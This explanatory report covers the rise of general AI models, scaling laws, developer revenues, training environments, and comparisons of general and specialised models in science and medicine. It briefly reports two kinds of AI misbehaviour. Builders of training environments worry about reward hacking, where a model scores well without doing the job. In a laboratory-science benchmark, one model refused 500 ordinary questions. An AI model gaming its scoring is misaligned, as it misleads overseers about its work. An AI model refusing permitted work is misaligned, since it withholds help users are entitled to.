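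The following year Radford's group trained a transformer on about 7,000 unpublished books, then fine-tuned copies on twelve language tests. These included judging whether one sentence follows from another and answering exam questions. The model beat the best earlier result on nine of the twelve, often one set by a system designed for that test alone. Google's BERT, another pre-trained transformer, did better still a few months later.

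This meant a developer could pay for one long training run on text and then fine-tune the resulting model for each new task, instead of paying for a full run every time, as DeepMind did for each game.

### What GPT-3 could and could not do

OpenAI then asked whether a large enough model would need fine-tuning at all. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), Tom Brown and colleagues trained eight models of the same general design, from one with 125 million adjustable numbers up to GPT-3. They tested the models on more than two dozen existing datasets and some new tasks they designed.

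In the main test, the researchers gave the model a text containing a short instruction, worked examples (usually 10 to 100) and a new question. The model's adjustable numbers did not change. It predicted what text should come next, and the researchers graded that as its answer. They also tested it with one example and with none. Larger models generally gained more from the examples than smaller ones.

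| Test | GPT-3 with a few examples | Best earlier result cited |
|---|---|---|
| Final word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 86.4% | 68.0% |
| General-knowledge questions (TriviaQA) | 71.2% | 68.0% |
| French to English translation, standard quality score | 39.2 | 35.0 |
| English to French translation, standard quality score | 32.6 | 45.6 |
| Questions in a conversation (CoQA) | 85.0 | 90.7 |
| Eight combined language tests (SuperGLUE) | 71.8 | 89.0 |
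| Reading questions that need arithmetic (DROP) | 36.5 | 89.1 |
| Whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences (WiC) | 49.4% | 76.1% |

Systems tuned to one task still won most of these comparisons, some by a wide margin. On the last test GPT-3 did no better than random guessing. It translated into English much better than out of it, probably because most of its training text was English. It added two-digit numbers almost perfectly but got only about 9 per cent of five-digit sums right.

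Some of GPT-3's wins over other systems are also uncertain. Brown and colleagues doubted that they had found the best translation systems to compare it with. A bug had also left some test questions in the training data. Retraining was too expensive, so they estimated the effect and marked the suspect results.

GPT-3 did not have the best score on reading comprehension, but the systems that scored higher each needed their own labelled data and training, while GPT-3 could be given a new task in a paragraph of text. OpenAI began selling access to it in June 2020, and customers could try it on tasks that OpenAI had not thought of.

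### Scaling laws

GPT-3 was a much larger purchase than earlier language models, and OpenAI had evidence beforehand that it would work. Jared Kaplan and colleagues, mostly at OpenAI, had published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* in January 2020. They trained many models of different sizes and found that prediction error fell along a smooth curve as computing power grew. If *C* is the amount of computation, sensibly divided between a larger model and more text, the error $L$ followed roughly

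$$L \propto C^{-0.05}$$

Ten times as much computation reduced the error by about 11 per cent, and a thousand times as much by about 29 per cent. These gains are small for the added computation, but they are steady, so a developer can measure the curve on small models and extend it to predict a large model's error before paying to train it. OpenAI later reported that it had accurately predicted GPT-4's final error from models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of the computation, which would be $10,000 worth on a $100 million run.

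An investor in a new reasoning method in 1975 had no such curve. Investing in general models still took a good deal of faith, because the curve predicts average error on text, but not when a model will be able to repair a computer program or what a customer would pay for that. In 2022, researchers at DeepMind showed that Kaplan's group had misjudged the best balance between model size and data, and that many large models had been trained on too little text. The basic finding still held, and companies could use the correction to spend their money better.

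### Revenue

Tom Brown, Kaplan and several other OpenAI researchers left to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenues are now tens of billions of dollars a year, though the evidence for one company's revenue is stronger than for the other's.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | OpenAI's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | No firm figure |
| 2024 | $386 million | About $3.7 billion |
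| 2025 | $4.59 billion | About $13 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.6 billion | Nearly $7 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion | About $10 billion |

Anthropic's figures come from documents it filed with the US securities regulator before selling shares to the public in November 2026. These are the more reliable numbers because a company can be sued for false statements in such documents. The yearly figures are in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses*, the second-quarter figures are in ANI's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*, and the third-quarter figures are in The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

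OpenAI has not published accounts of this kind. Its figure for 2024 comes from press reports. The $13 billion for 2025, against spending of $34 billion, comes from a Financial Times report relayed in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). The third-quarter figure comes from one unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion*, and the second-quarter figure is calculated from the growth rate in the same article. Bloomberg notes that the two companies have historically counted revenue differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable.

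"Annualised" revenue needs more caution. A company that earned $1 billion last month may report annualised revenue of $12 billion, even if customers leave next month. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion at the end of 2025, when actual revenue for the year was about $13 billion. Both figures can be correct, because a fast-growing company earns more per month at the end of the year than it did on average.

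In late September 2026, *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources for that figure. Friar later said it was close to $50 billion at the end of that month, which is easier to believe. At $70 billion a year, OpenAI would have earned about $5.8 billion in September, leaving only $4.2 billion for July and August together. Annual recurring revenue was still about $50 billion at the end of November, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times. Insiders blamed a poor reception for GPT-6.2, the company's newest model. Anthropic's annual recurring revenue was $81 billion at the end of October, according to Mint's *Anthropic shares soar 21% in blockbuster debut*.

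Building general models has not been consistently profitable. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. OpenAI reportedly lost $10.9 billion on operations in the third quarter, more than its revenue, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

Both companies have promised to spend far more than they earn. The Tech Portal puts Anthropic's purchase and lease commitments at about $895 billion, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within a year. The total equals about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. The Journal article puts OpenAI's computing commitments at around $750 billion by the end of the decade, or nearly 19 years of revenue at its third-quarter pace. The companies are counting on growth to close the gap. Goldman Sachs analysts, cited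 by Mint, expect 2030 to be the first year Anthropic produces more cash than it uses.

### Back to defined tasks

These companies sell general models, but they now train them on a great many defined tasks. After pre-training, the models go through *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts a task, receives a score, and is adjusted to make high-scoring attempts more likely. A *training environment* consists of the task, the software in which the model attempts it, and the scoring.

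ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* explains how this works with slide decks. A developer asks a supplier for a copy of PowerPoint that a model can operate. The supplier hires people who make slides for a living, such as management consultants and designers, to write a marking scheme. The model then makes many decks, which are bad at first. Each receives a score, and the model gradually shifts towards whatever scores well. For programming, suppliers buy records of real companies' software, including old bugs and how engineers fixed them. They give the model the broken version and check whether it can fix the bug.

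Epoch AI, a research organisation, interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. The first environments were for mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. Suppliers now see strong growth in environments for office work, such as filing reports and handling spreadsheets. The interviewees worried most about *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score without doing the job. Developers who buy many environments therefore face this old problem with benchmarks in each one.

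Much of the scoring depends on professionals. *This doctor is training AI to do her job* (Gold, 2026) describes Alice Chiao, who used to teach emergency medicine at Stanford and now works through a company called Mercor. She puts questions from her own practice to a model and grades the answers against criteria that she and other doctors agreed. Mercor has tens of thousands of such experts in fields from law to wine, and some earn hundreds of dollars an hour. Its revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91 per cent of it from AI model developers, according to a leaked document summarised in Chinese in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”* (茄子, 2026). OpenAI also hired more than 100 former investment bankers directly in 2025 to train its financial products, according to Semafor's *The investment banking AI push is a rising tide* (2026).

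This is partly similar to what knowledge engineers did in the 1980s. But marking schemes from bankers and doctors now train the same model, which could already read a balance sheet to some extent before any banker contributed.

### Where the breadth comes from

Perhaps, then, a modern general model is broad only because its developer has paid to train it on thousands of narrow tasks. ChinaTalk gives some support to this view. It says that models improve between versions within a generation entirely because of training after the pre-training run, and that a model suddenly works well in Google Docs because somebody trained it to use Google Docs.

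Chetan Rane of Scale AI, another supplier, told Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, that more than half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months before. He thought some of the skill carried over to new situations, but saw "fundamental limitations". He also saw models diverging as some developers concentrated on programming and others on office work or consumers. Rane has a commercial interest in this view, because a company that sells environments does better if each skill needs its own. However, his customers keep buying environments even though they would benefit if each skill didn't need its own.

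However, GPT-3 had a wide range of abilities before anyone gave it this kind of training. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, gives OpenAI's o3 as a later example. The model could work out where a photo was taken by zooming in and reasoning about the details. According to SemiAnalysis, OpenAI had not explicitly trained it to do this, although it had trained the model to use tools and to reason.

The exercises alone would probably not have been enough, because reinforcement learning needs some successes to reinforce. A model that produces an acceptable slide deck once in 50 attempts will succeed about 20 times in a thousand, and training can build on those successes. A network that starts from random numbers would produce gibberish every time and learn nothing. Pre-training on broad text makes the model succeed often enough to learn from a narrow exercise.

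The exercises then make the ability reliable enough to sell. Suppose a job takes 20 steps, a model gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The model will finish about 36 per cent of jobs correctly. If practice raises its accuracy on each step to 99 per cent, it will finish about 82 per cent correctly. A model probably learns to do most of its tasks to a low standard from broad data, but it increasingly reaches a professional standard through training on many narrow objectives.

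It is hard to say how much each contributes. A fair test would leave one profession out of the exercises, then compare the model's work in that profession before and after training on the others. Developers rarely disclose which exercises they used, so outsiders can't run this test. If skill carries over well, the developer can save money by stopping after exercises for a few hundred professions. Otherwise, adapting a model to each difficult task could remain expensive, and the developer would pay instead of the customer.

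### Mission or profit?

Profit is a poor explanation of how DeepMind and OpenAI began. Someone who wanted to make money from deep learning in 2015 could have improved advertising, as Google and Meta did, or sold a program for one industry. Promising AGI without a product to sell was an unlikely way to make money. The founders also said they wanted to build AGI before they had any revenue, so they didn't invent the goal later to justify the revenue.

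Stated missions still deserve some suspicion. A grand aim helps a small company hire researchers who could earn more elsewhere. And an investor offered up to 100 times his money in 2019 could have found the terms attractive for purely financial reasons, if he thought there was even a small chance of AGI.

The success of DeepMind and OpenAI also makes it easy to overestimate the role of their mission. Others, including Lenat with Cyc, had the same ambition and achieved much less. DeepMind and OpenAI also had money for computing and a method that kept improving with more computing. Google had both too, and its researchers invented the transformer, yet OpenAI was the first to sell a general language model widely. A company that makes its money from search has less reason to rush out a product that might replace search. The mission seems to best explain who tried early, and the scaling results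 explain why it was worth continuing.

Profit explains much more of the spending in 2026. OpenAI now gets most of its revenue from businesses, according to Reuters' *OpenAI, ready to IPO in 2027, now counts majority of sales* (2026), and it sells advertising in ChatGPT at an annualised rate of $3 billion. In its filing, Anthropic values the work of the world's knowledge workers at more than $40 trillion a year, ANI reports. One per cent of that would be $400 billion, more than any product for a single profession is likely to earn.

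Anthropic's legal structure preserves some of the older purpose. The company is a public benefit corporation, and a trust elects four of its seven directors, whom ordinary shareholders cannot outvote. This structure might restrain the company when safety and revenue conflict, but it does little to make the company narrower, because the mission and the $895 billion of commitments both give it reason to build a model that can do more kinds of work. Customers exert pressure in the other direction. Anthropic warns in its filing that they may switch to cheaper or open-source models.

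## Do specialised models still beat general ones at specialised work?

A bank or hospital can use a general-purpose AI model as it comes, or a specialised model trained on financial or medical data. For work with text and images, most comparisons from 2025 and 2026 give little support to the common expectation that the specialised model will be more accurate, although the models compared usually differed in size and age as well as in training. Narrow systems keep a clear lead in some scientific tasks, including predicting protein structures and the weather.

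The best-known early attempt was BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion parameters that the financial data company Bloomberg announced in 2023. It was trained largely on the company's own collection of financial news, filings and prices. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (Hasan, Oettl and Samila, 2025) reports that it was more accurate than GPT-3 on financial tasks, but that GPT-4 later beat it. By rough estimates, GPT-4 took about 100 times as much computation to train. This result was discouraging for anyone planning to build a financial model from scratch, but it doesn't show that the financial data was useless, since GPT-4's greater scale could have outweighed the benefit of that data.

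### Questions about laboratory results

*Science Edge Evaluation* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 models on 1,116 questions about experiments in chemistry, biology and materials science. Scientists wrote the questions from published papers and their own laboratory data. In a typical question, the model is given a spectrum, a microscope image or a table of measurements and has to identify the conclusion the evidence supports.

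The 24 general models averaged 37.3 per cent of the questions right, and the four models specialised in science averaged 25.0 per cent. The best general model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, scored 54.9 per cent. The best specialised model, Intern-S2, scored 32.8 per cent, which beat eight of the general models. One of those eight, Claude Opus 5.5, refused to answer 500 questions, and the researchers counted refusals as wrong. It got 56 per cent of the remaining questions right, though these may have been easier than the ones it refused.

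All four specialised models come from one family, Intern, because few other science models can handle the images. Their average may therefore reflect one developer's choices as much as specialisation. The researchers work at Alibaba, which makes three of the general models, though its best model ranked only eighth. They acknowledge that their comparison does not separate specialisation from differences in size, training or settings.

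The specialised models seem to have had particular trouble with the images. Removing the images lowered Gemini 4 Argon's score from 54.9 to 31.4 per cent. The score of Intern-S1-Pro, which came last of the 28 models, fell only from 16.3 to 15.6 per cent, so the images had apparently given it almost no help.

The researchers also sorted the wrong answers by their main cause. For three of the four specialised models, about 40 per cent of the errors came from relying on familiar science instead of what the image showed. The median for all 28 models was 21.5 per cent. Heavy training on scientific text could plausibly encourage this mistake, but the fourth specialised model's share was only slightly above the median.

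### One model as both specialist and generalist

In tests by its developers at Shanghai AI Laboratory, Intern-S1-Pro scored 55.5 on SciReasoner, a set of 149 scientific tasks, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 14.7 and GPT-5.2 scored 13.6 (Zou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Intern-S1-Pro*). On a benchmark about DNA, RNA and protein sequences, Intern-S1-Pro scored 52.5 and Gemini 3 Pro scored 12.0.

The developers had trained Intern-S1-Pro on data from that sequence benchmark, so its training had covered this kind of question. Gemini 3 Pro beat it on two tests that depend on interpreting scientific images, by 58.9 to 52.7 and 69.0 to 63.3. These results, along with Intern-S1-Pro's poor result in Han and colleagues' test, suggest that specialised training helps most when the test closely resembles the training.

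Zou and colleagues also compared Intern-S1-Pro, as the general model, with a smaller language model trained specifically for biology. Both had learned from the same underlying biological data. Intern-S1-Pro can reasonably be called general because it scored 86.6 on a broad test of academic knowledge, close to Gemini 3 Pro's 89.3.

Intern-S1-Pro averaged 52.45 over 21 biological tasks, and the biology model averaged 39.24. The biology model was ahead on four tasks, including sorting certain RNA molecules into families, where it led by 63.09 to 34.50. Without two of the tasks, Intern-S1-Pro's overall lead would shrink from about 13 points to about 8. On one of those two, predicting how brightly a protein glows, it scored 78.14 and the biology model scored 2.57.

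This is fairly good evidence that a large general model can learn a specialised subject from the same information as a smaller specialised model, and often learn it better. It is weaker evidence that general training was the reason, because Intern-S1-Pro was also larger and its developers had rewritten the biological data in more fluent language. To find out, they would have needed to train a model of the same size on the rewritten biological data alone.

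### Medical images

Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025) came closer to a fair test in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?* They tested 18 vision-language models, which work with both images and text, on 12 public datasets from radiology, pathology, dermatology and ophthalmology. They mostly compared medical models with general models from the same family, such as Google's MedGemma (about 5 billion parameters) and Gemma (about 4 billion).

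Some of the models had to detect disease. Their score was the chance, as a percentage, that a model would rank a diseased image above a healthy one, so guessing would give 50. Others had to answer questions about images, and their score was the percentage they answered correctly. The researchers tested the models as released and after a little extra training on the task. For disease detection, they left the model unchanged and trained a small classifier on its output. For question answering, they fine-tuned a small part of the model.

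| Comparison | Detecting disease | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|
| Neither model has extra training | Medical models ahead by 4 points, which could be chance | Medical models ahead by 7 points |
| Only the general model has extra training | General models ahead by 18 points | General models ahead by 9 points |
| Both have extra training, on image types unfamiliar to the medical model | General models ahead by 5 points, which could be chance | General models ahead by 6 points |

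The medical models had some advantage without extra training, but it varied widely between datasets. On two of the disease datasets, only the best medical model beat the general ones. A little training greatly improved the general models. On a set of chest X-rays, their average score rose from 50.4, no better than guessing, to 84.5, close to the best medical model's.

The second comparison in the table is unfair to the medical models, because a hospital with enough labelled images to train a general model could use them to train a medical one instead. In the third, both models were trained on labelled images, but only on kinds that were rare or absent in the medical models' original training data. None of the comparisons trains both on kinds that were common in that data, where a medical model would be most likely to do better.

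The models being compared also sometimes differed in size. In one family, the medical model was more than four times as large as the general one. In another, the general model BLIP-2 was about six times as large as the largest medical model. Zhong and colleagues also could not rule out that some models' original training data included the test images.

Retinal scans are a useful test because the best-known specialised model, RETFound, is unusually large. It has 303 million parameters and was first trained on images of the retina. In *When Do Domain-Specific Foundation Models Justify Their Cost?*, Isztl, Spitznagel and colleagues (2025) compared it with models of 23 million to 87 million parameters that were first trained on general photographs. They made the comparison after training each model on the same four medical tasks.

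| Task | RETFound's accuracy | Best general model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting cross-sectional scans into eight categories | 97.29% | 97.96% |
| Grading swelling caused by diabetes | 99.06% | 99.24% |
| Detecting glaucoma | 92.57% | 93.19% |
| Grading diabetic damage to the retina | 71.15% | 69.61% |

The general models did best on three of the four tasks, although the best of them were less than a tenth of RETFound's size. Models trained beforehand on either photographs or retinal images were on average 5 to 18 percentage points more accurate than models trained from scratch.

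The differences between RETFound and the best general models are too small to be strong evidence that either is better. A difference of 0.18 percentage points would be about four images even if the researchers had tested on all 2,264 images in the diabetic swelling collection, and they tested on only part of it. They trained each model from one random starting point and reported its best score during 100 passes through the training data. Repeating the experiment could easily reverse some of the results. On glaucoma, RETFound was already slightly ahead on two other measures of performance.

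The models also differed in design. RETFound is a plain vision transformer, while the most successful general models used newer designs. RETFound beat ViT-base, the most similar general model, on all four tasks, but RETFound was three and a half times as large. The study is a good reason not to assume that a hospital needs RETFound, but it cannot show whether training on retinal images would improve one of the newer, smaller designs.

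### Doctors' questions

A 2026 dispute about clinical AI shows how much the choice of test can matter. In June, *Nature Medicine* published a study by Krithik Vishwanath, Eric Oermann and colleagues that compared three general models with two products for doctors, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) describes the study and the argument that followed.

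EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests* reports a comparison of three general models, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, with two medical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate. On questions from the US medical licensing exam, Gemini scored 97.4 per cent, compared with 89.6 per cent for OpenEvidence and 88.4 per cent for UpToDate. On realistic medical conversations, the general models scored between 77.0 and 88.0 per cent, and the medical products just over 60 per cent.

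The study's peer reviewers pointed out that the general models' training data may have included the benchmark answers. AI models had also marked the answers, and they might have given higher scores to answers like their own. The researchers responded by adding 100 real questions from doctors. Three doctors rated each answer without knowing which system had produced it, and they too preferred the general models.

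Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who was not involved in the study, thought this was its most convincing part, but she said the general models' more fluent and conversational answers would give them an advantage. UpToDate objected that the sample was small and that outsiders could not reproduce the results because the researchers had published only some of the questions.

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction. It claimed that the researchers had asked for access to its system to build a competing product, and had not disclosed this. Oermann said they had disclosed relevant interests as the journal required. A later preprint found that OpenEvidence beat the general models, but the company had helped develop and carry out the data collection and paid the doctors who rated the answers.

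The blind ratings are better evidence than the exam scores, because contamination is less likely and the doctors had no obvious reason to prefer any system. But 100 questions are too few to show which system is safer, and Spichak found little evidence that any of them improves patients' health. A product may be more useful than its exam score suggests. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a medical research and education centre, looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but uses a general model for difficult cases.

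### Why size and age make comparisons difficult

Most specialised models are smaller or older than the general models they compete with. A developer often starts with an existing general model and spends months training it on medical or scientific data. By the time the specialised model is ready, better general models may be available.

*Science Edge Evaluation* reports large gains within a single year. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6, Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, all from 2026, scored 25.6, 38.7 and 44.2 per cent. That 18.6-point rise is larger than the 12-point gap between the general and specialised averages. Specialised models improved quickly too. Intern-S1-Pro scored 16.3 per cent, and its successor Intern-S2, released the same year, scored twice that. A comparison between a specialised model from January and a general one from October could therefore mostly measure nine months of progress.

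Size matters partly because breadth uses up a model's capacity. Zou and colleagues cite earlier translation research in which a model for hundreds of language pairs was 90 times as large as a model for one pair. They also found that scientific records and ordinary text can interfere with each other during training, so they gave the two kinds of data different opening instructions. A small model that also has to learn law, cookery and programming may have less capacity left for chemistry. A much larger model can learn all these subjects and still learn more chemistry than the small specialist.

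However, size does not explain every result. Intern-S1-Pro came last in *Science Edge Evaluation* despite having a trillion parameters, though it uses only about 22 billion of them for each piece of text. RETFound was much larger than its rivals but won only one of four tasks.

A fair test of specialisation would start with two copies of the same model. Researchers would train one copy further on medical data and the other for just as long on general data. They would then either fine-tune both copies on the same examples or fine-tune neither, and test both on cases collected after all training had finished. They would also need to repeat the experiment from several random starting points and at several model sizes. To account for cost per use, they could compare models that cost the same to run instead of models of the same size.

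The mismatch in size and age matters less to a hospital choosing a product, because it needs to know which available system works better and can rent a huge general model without paying to train it. The market could also make the mismatch last. Medicine has far fewer customers than general AI, so a medical developer will usually have less money for large models and frequent updates. Specialised models could then keep losing these comparisons even if specialisation would help at equal size and age.

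### Protein structures and weather

AlphaFold is the clearest example of a narrow system that excels at a specialised task. A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that usually folds into a particular shape. AlphaFold 2, the 2020 version, predicts that shape from the order of the protein's amino acids and the sequences of related proteins. If two positions in the chain tend to change together across related proteins, they are probably close together in the folded shape. The network uses such clues to calculate a 3D position for each atom.

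In the 2020 CASP contest, AlphaFold 2's median error for the main chain of a protein was 0.96 ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), which is less than the width of an atom. The next best method's median error was 2.8 ångströms.

Weather forecasting is another strong case. GraphCast, which Google DeepMind published in 2023, uses the state of the world's atmosphere now and six hours ago to predict its state six hours from now. It then uses that prediction to make the next one, reaching a ten-day forecast after 40 steps. This takes less than a minute on one specialised chip.

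GraphCast's developers trained it on 39 years of past weather and compared it with the main forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, which used a supercomputer to solve equations from physics. They checked 1,380 combinations of quantity, altitude and time ahead, such as temperature at a certain height three days later, and GraphCast was more accurate on 90 per cent of them. The centre has run its own AI forecasting model alongside its physics-based one since February 2025.

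AlphaFold and GraphCast beat other specialised methods, not general-purpose language models. As of late 2026, no published test seems to show a general language model without specialised tools matching the best systems for predicting protein structure or global weather. This doesn't prove that a general model couldn't match them, but there are good reasons to expect the narrow systems to stay ahead.

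One reason is the format of the data. GraphCast describes the atmosphere at a single moment with about 235 million numbers. If each number took three pieces of text, a language model would have to read about 700 million pieces for one moment, but many leading models accept only about a million at a time. Two neighbouring places on a map might also end up thousands of pieces apart in the text, whereas GraphCast's network connects them directly.

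Another reason is that the right answer can be measured. Experiments can measure a protein's shape, and a temperature forecast can be checked the next day. Developers can therefore train a system to reduce the difference between its predictions and the measurements, which is almost exactly what its users want. There is no comparable measure for the best answer to a doctor's question, because two good doctors may disagree about it.

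General knowledge also adds less to these tasks. A language model can learn a lot about diseases from textbooks, but written descriptions of storms contain little of the detail needed to calculate next week's air pressure over the Atlantic. Decades of consistent measurements contain much more of it. Similarly, Gemini's general training added little to YouTube recommendations once the model had learned from YouTube's own data.

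Zou and colleagues provide some direct evidence about data format. They gave Intern-S1-Pro a separate component that can process series of up to a million measurements, such as electrical signals from the brain or heart, without turning them into text. They then compared Intern-S1-Pro with general models that received the measurements as text or pictures. Intern-S1-Pro scored higher on all nine tasks they reported, but its lead varied widely. On one task it scored 88.3 out of 100 and the best of the other models scored 17.9, while on another the scores were 65.6 and 64.1.

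The general models in that test included GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini, which were small and already dated in 2026, so their size and age probably explain part of the gap. Intern-S1-Pro is also a broad model, and its success suggests that a general model can handle unusual data if its developers add a suitable component, so breadth may not be the main obstacle.

A general model can also use a narrow one. An agent that can write and run programs could send a protein sequence to AlphaFold and explain the result to a biologist. The biologist would get a good prediction from a single assistant, even though the language model could not have made it. With such tools, a general assistant could serve users as well as a specialised model does, while leaving specialists as much reason as before to improve AlphaFold.

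The leading scientific systems are becoming broader within their own fields. AlphaFold 3 predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Microsoft researchers trained Aurora, published in 2025, on several kinds of weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it to forecast air pollution, ocean waves and the paths of tropical cyclones. Neither system can do unrelated tasks such as writing a letter.

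### When each kind wins

A general-purpose model is usually the better first choice for work that is mostly reading, writing and reasoning about ordinary documents or images. It is likely to be newer and larger than a specialised alternative, and it can combine knowledge from several fields. A buyer should still try it on examples from the job, because even the best general model got only 54.9 per cent of the laboratory questions right.

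A specialised model is most likely to beat a general one when the job closely matches its training and the buyer has no labelled examples. A clinic that wants to ask questions about chest X-rays but cannot train a model itself, for example, might do better with a medical model already trained on many of them. Specialised training may also be worth paying for when the categories are hard to tell apart, as with the grades of diabetic eye damage that RETFound identified best.

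The choice is harder if the clinic has even a few hundred labelled images. In one of Zhong and colleagues' tests, general models given extra training on only 364 retinal images averaged 77.9 for detecting disease, compared with 75.9 for the best medical model without extra training. The test set had only 56 images, so this is close to a tie. The clinic would learn more by training both models on most of its own images and comparing them on the rest.

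A narrow system makes most sense when the data are precise measurements that don't fit well into text, there are enough past results to learn from, and new predictions can be scored reliably. Protein and weather prediction meet these conditions unusually well, but many business tasks meet only some of them. A factory may have millions of sensor readings, for example, but records of only five serious breakdowns. A narrow system trained on this data might learn what normal operation looks like, but it would have very little evidence of what happens just before a machine fails.

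## What do companies choose when they buy or build AI today?

Most companies that buy AI in 2026 buy access to general-purpose models. Many have been looking for cheaper ones, but the popularity of cheap general-purpose models is poor evidence of demand for narrow systems, because these models can still do tasks as different as translating a contract and repairing a program. Some companies buy narrower products, which vary considerably in how narrow they are.

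### What Ramp's customers pay for

The most detailed spending figures come from Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for American businesses. In October 2026, 56.8 per cent of its customers paid for AI, according to Ramp's *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (2026). Of all Ramp's customers, 44.8 per cent paid Anthropic and 40.6 per cent paid OpenAI, so more than three-quarters of the businesses that paid for AI paid a developer of general models.

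Ramp separates "frontier" models, the most capable and expensive ones, from cheaper "standard" models. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that the frontier share of tokens, the words and parts of words that a model reads or writes, fell from a peak of 53 per cent in August to 45 per cent in early September. The newsletter Big Technology mistakenly described these figures as shares of "AI dollars", while Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, correctly calls them shares of usage. The August peak was brief, since the share was below 45 per cent at the beginning of July.

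Frontier models have a much larger share of spending than of tokens. They accounted for 69.5 per cent of spending in October, up slightly from 67.7 per cent. If they had 45 per cent of tokens when they had 68 per cent of spending, customers were paying about two and a half times as much per token for them as for standard models.

The average price Ramp's customers paid fell quickly, from $1.15 per million tokens in March to 68 cents in early September, and the November update reports another drop of 21 per cent in a month. Developers cut their prices, including an 80 per cent cut by OpenAI for one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and customers moved to cheaper models. Some businesses told Ramp that they now set a standard model as the default for all staff. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* had already described slower demand than expected for Fable, one of Anthropic's frontier models.

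These averages mostly reflect a few heavy users. One per cent of the businesses account for 80 per cent of what Ramp's customers pay OpenAI and Anthropic. Most of that one per cent are venture-backed companies in technology, finance and technical services.

| Group of businesses, October 2026 | AI spending per employee per month |
|---|---|
| Top 1 per cent | $10,200 |
| Top 10 per cent | $801 |
| Median business | $16.32 |

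Engineering teams accounted for 72 per cent of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. A few hundred software companies could therefore shift the totals by changing their default model, even if the typical business changed nothing. The typical business spends about as much per employee as one cheap subscription costs.

Ramp also revises its figures for the top group after publication. It first put that group's July spending at about $7,400 per employee, then at $7,976. *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 3* put it at $9,873, after Ramp added more AI suppliers to its estimates. A fall of a few per cent in one month is therefore weak evidence of a trend. Total AI spending reached a new peak in October, though it grew by only 1.65 per cent that month.

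Customer support grew from 0.8 per cent of classified spending in June to 13.3 per cent in October. Ramp expects support teams to choose cheaper and faster models because many customers' questions are simple. If they do, the standard models' share could plausibly grow again.

The figures also give some indication of how much AI works without people. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, found that businesses' token use is steady through the working week and drops sharply at weekends, as other company card spending does. Agents running around the clock would use about as many tokens on Sundays as on Tuesdays, so they are unlikely to account for much of the total. Staff could still be starting agents in the morning and leaving them to work for several hours.

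### Cheaper general models

Big Technology gives list prices for a leading model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and a cheaper one, Meta's Muse Spark. Developers charge separately for input tokens, which the model reads, and output tokens, which it writes. The last column shows the price of a job in which a model reads 100,000 tokens, roughly the length of a short novel, and writes 10,000.

| Model | Per million input tokens | Per million output tokens | Cost of the job |
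|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10.00 | $50.00 | $1.50 |
| Muse Spark | $1.25 | $4.25 | About $0.17 |

Astra costs about nine times as much as Muse Spark for this job, if both models use the same number of tokens. Whether Astra is worth the extra money depends on how often each model fails and how much a failure costs. Suppose Astra does 95 per cent of the jobs correctly, Muse Spark does 80 per cent, and a person has to redo the rest. Muse Spark is cheaper overall if redoing a job costs less than about $9. Having a clerk correct an invoice might cost less than that, but paying an engineer to find a fault in a program would cost far more.

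Meta is a reasonable example of a company deciding that a second-tier general model is good enough. It built Muse, a personal agent that people can connect to services such as Gmail, on models below the frontier. Big Technology's writer had expected this to make the product obsolete, but after a few weeks he thought it worked quite well. That is only one person's opinion, and Muse still had fewer than a million daily users.

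Muse and the standard models that businesses now set as defaults are all broad products. A company that switches from Astra to Muse Spark gives up some reliability on hard tasks. Morris and colleagues use a stricter definition of generality that counts only tasks done to a given standard, and by that definition the cheaper model may be somewhat less general. It is still much closer in breadth to Astra than to a fraud detector.

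### Routing

*Model routing* means sending each request to the cheapest model that seems good enough for it. Sending a million jobs like the one in the table to Astra costs a company $1.5 million. If a router can send the easiest 80 per cent to Muse Spark instead, the bill falls to about $434,000.

The router has to estimate how hard a job is before any model has tried it. A company could instead try the cheap model, Muse Spark, first and pass the job to Astra only if the result fails a check. With the same 80 per cent success rate, this would cost about $468,000, because the company pays for Muse Spark on every job and for Astra on the failures. This method suits programming, where software can test the result, better than legal advice, where a lawyer may take as long to check an answer as to write it.

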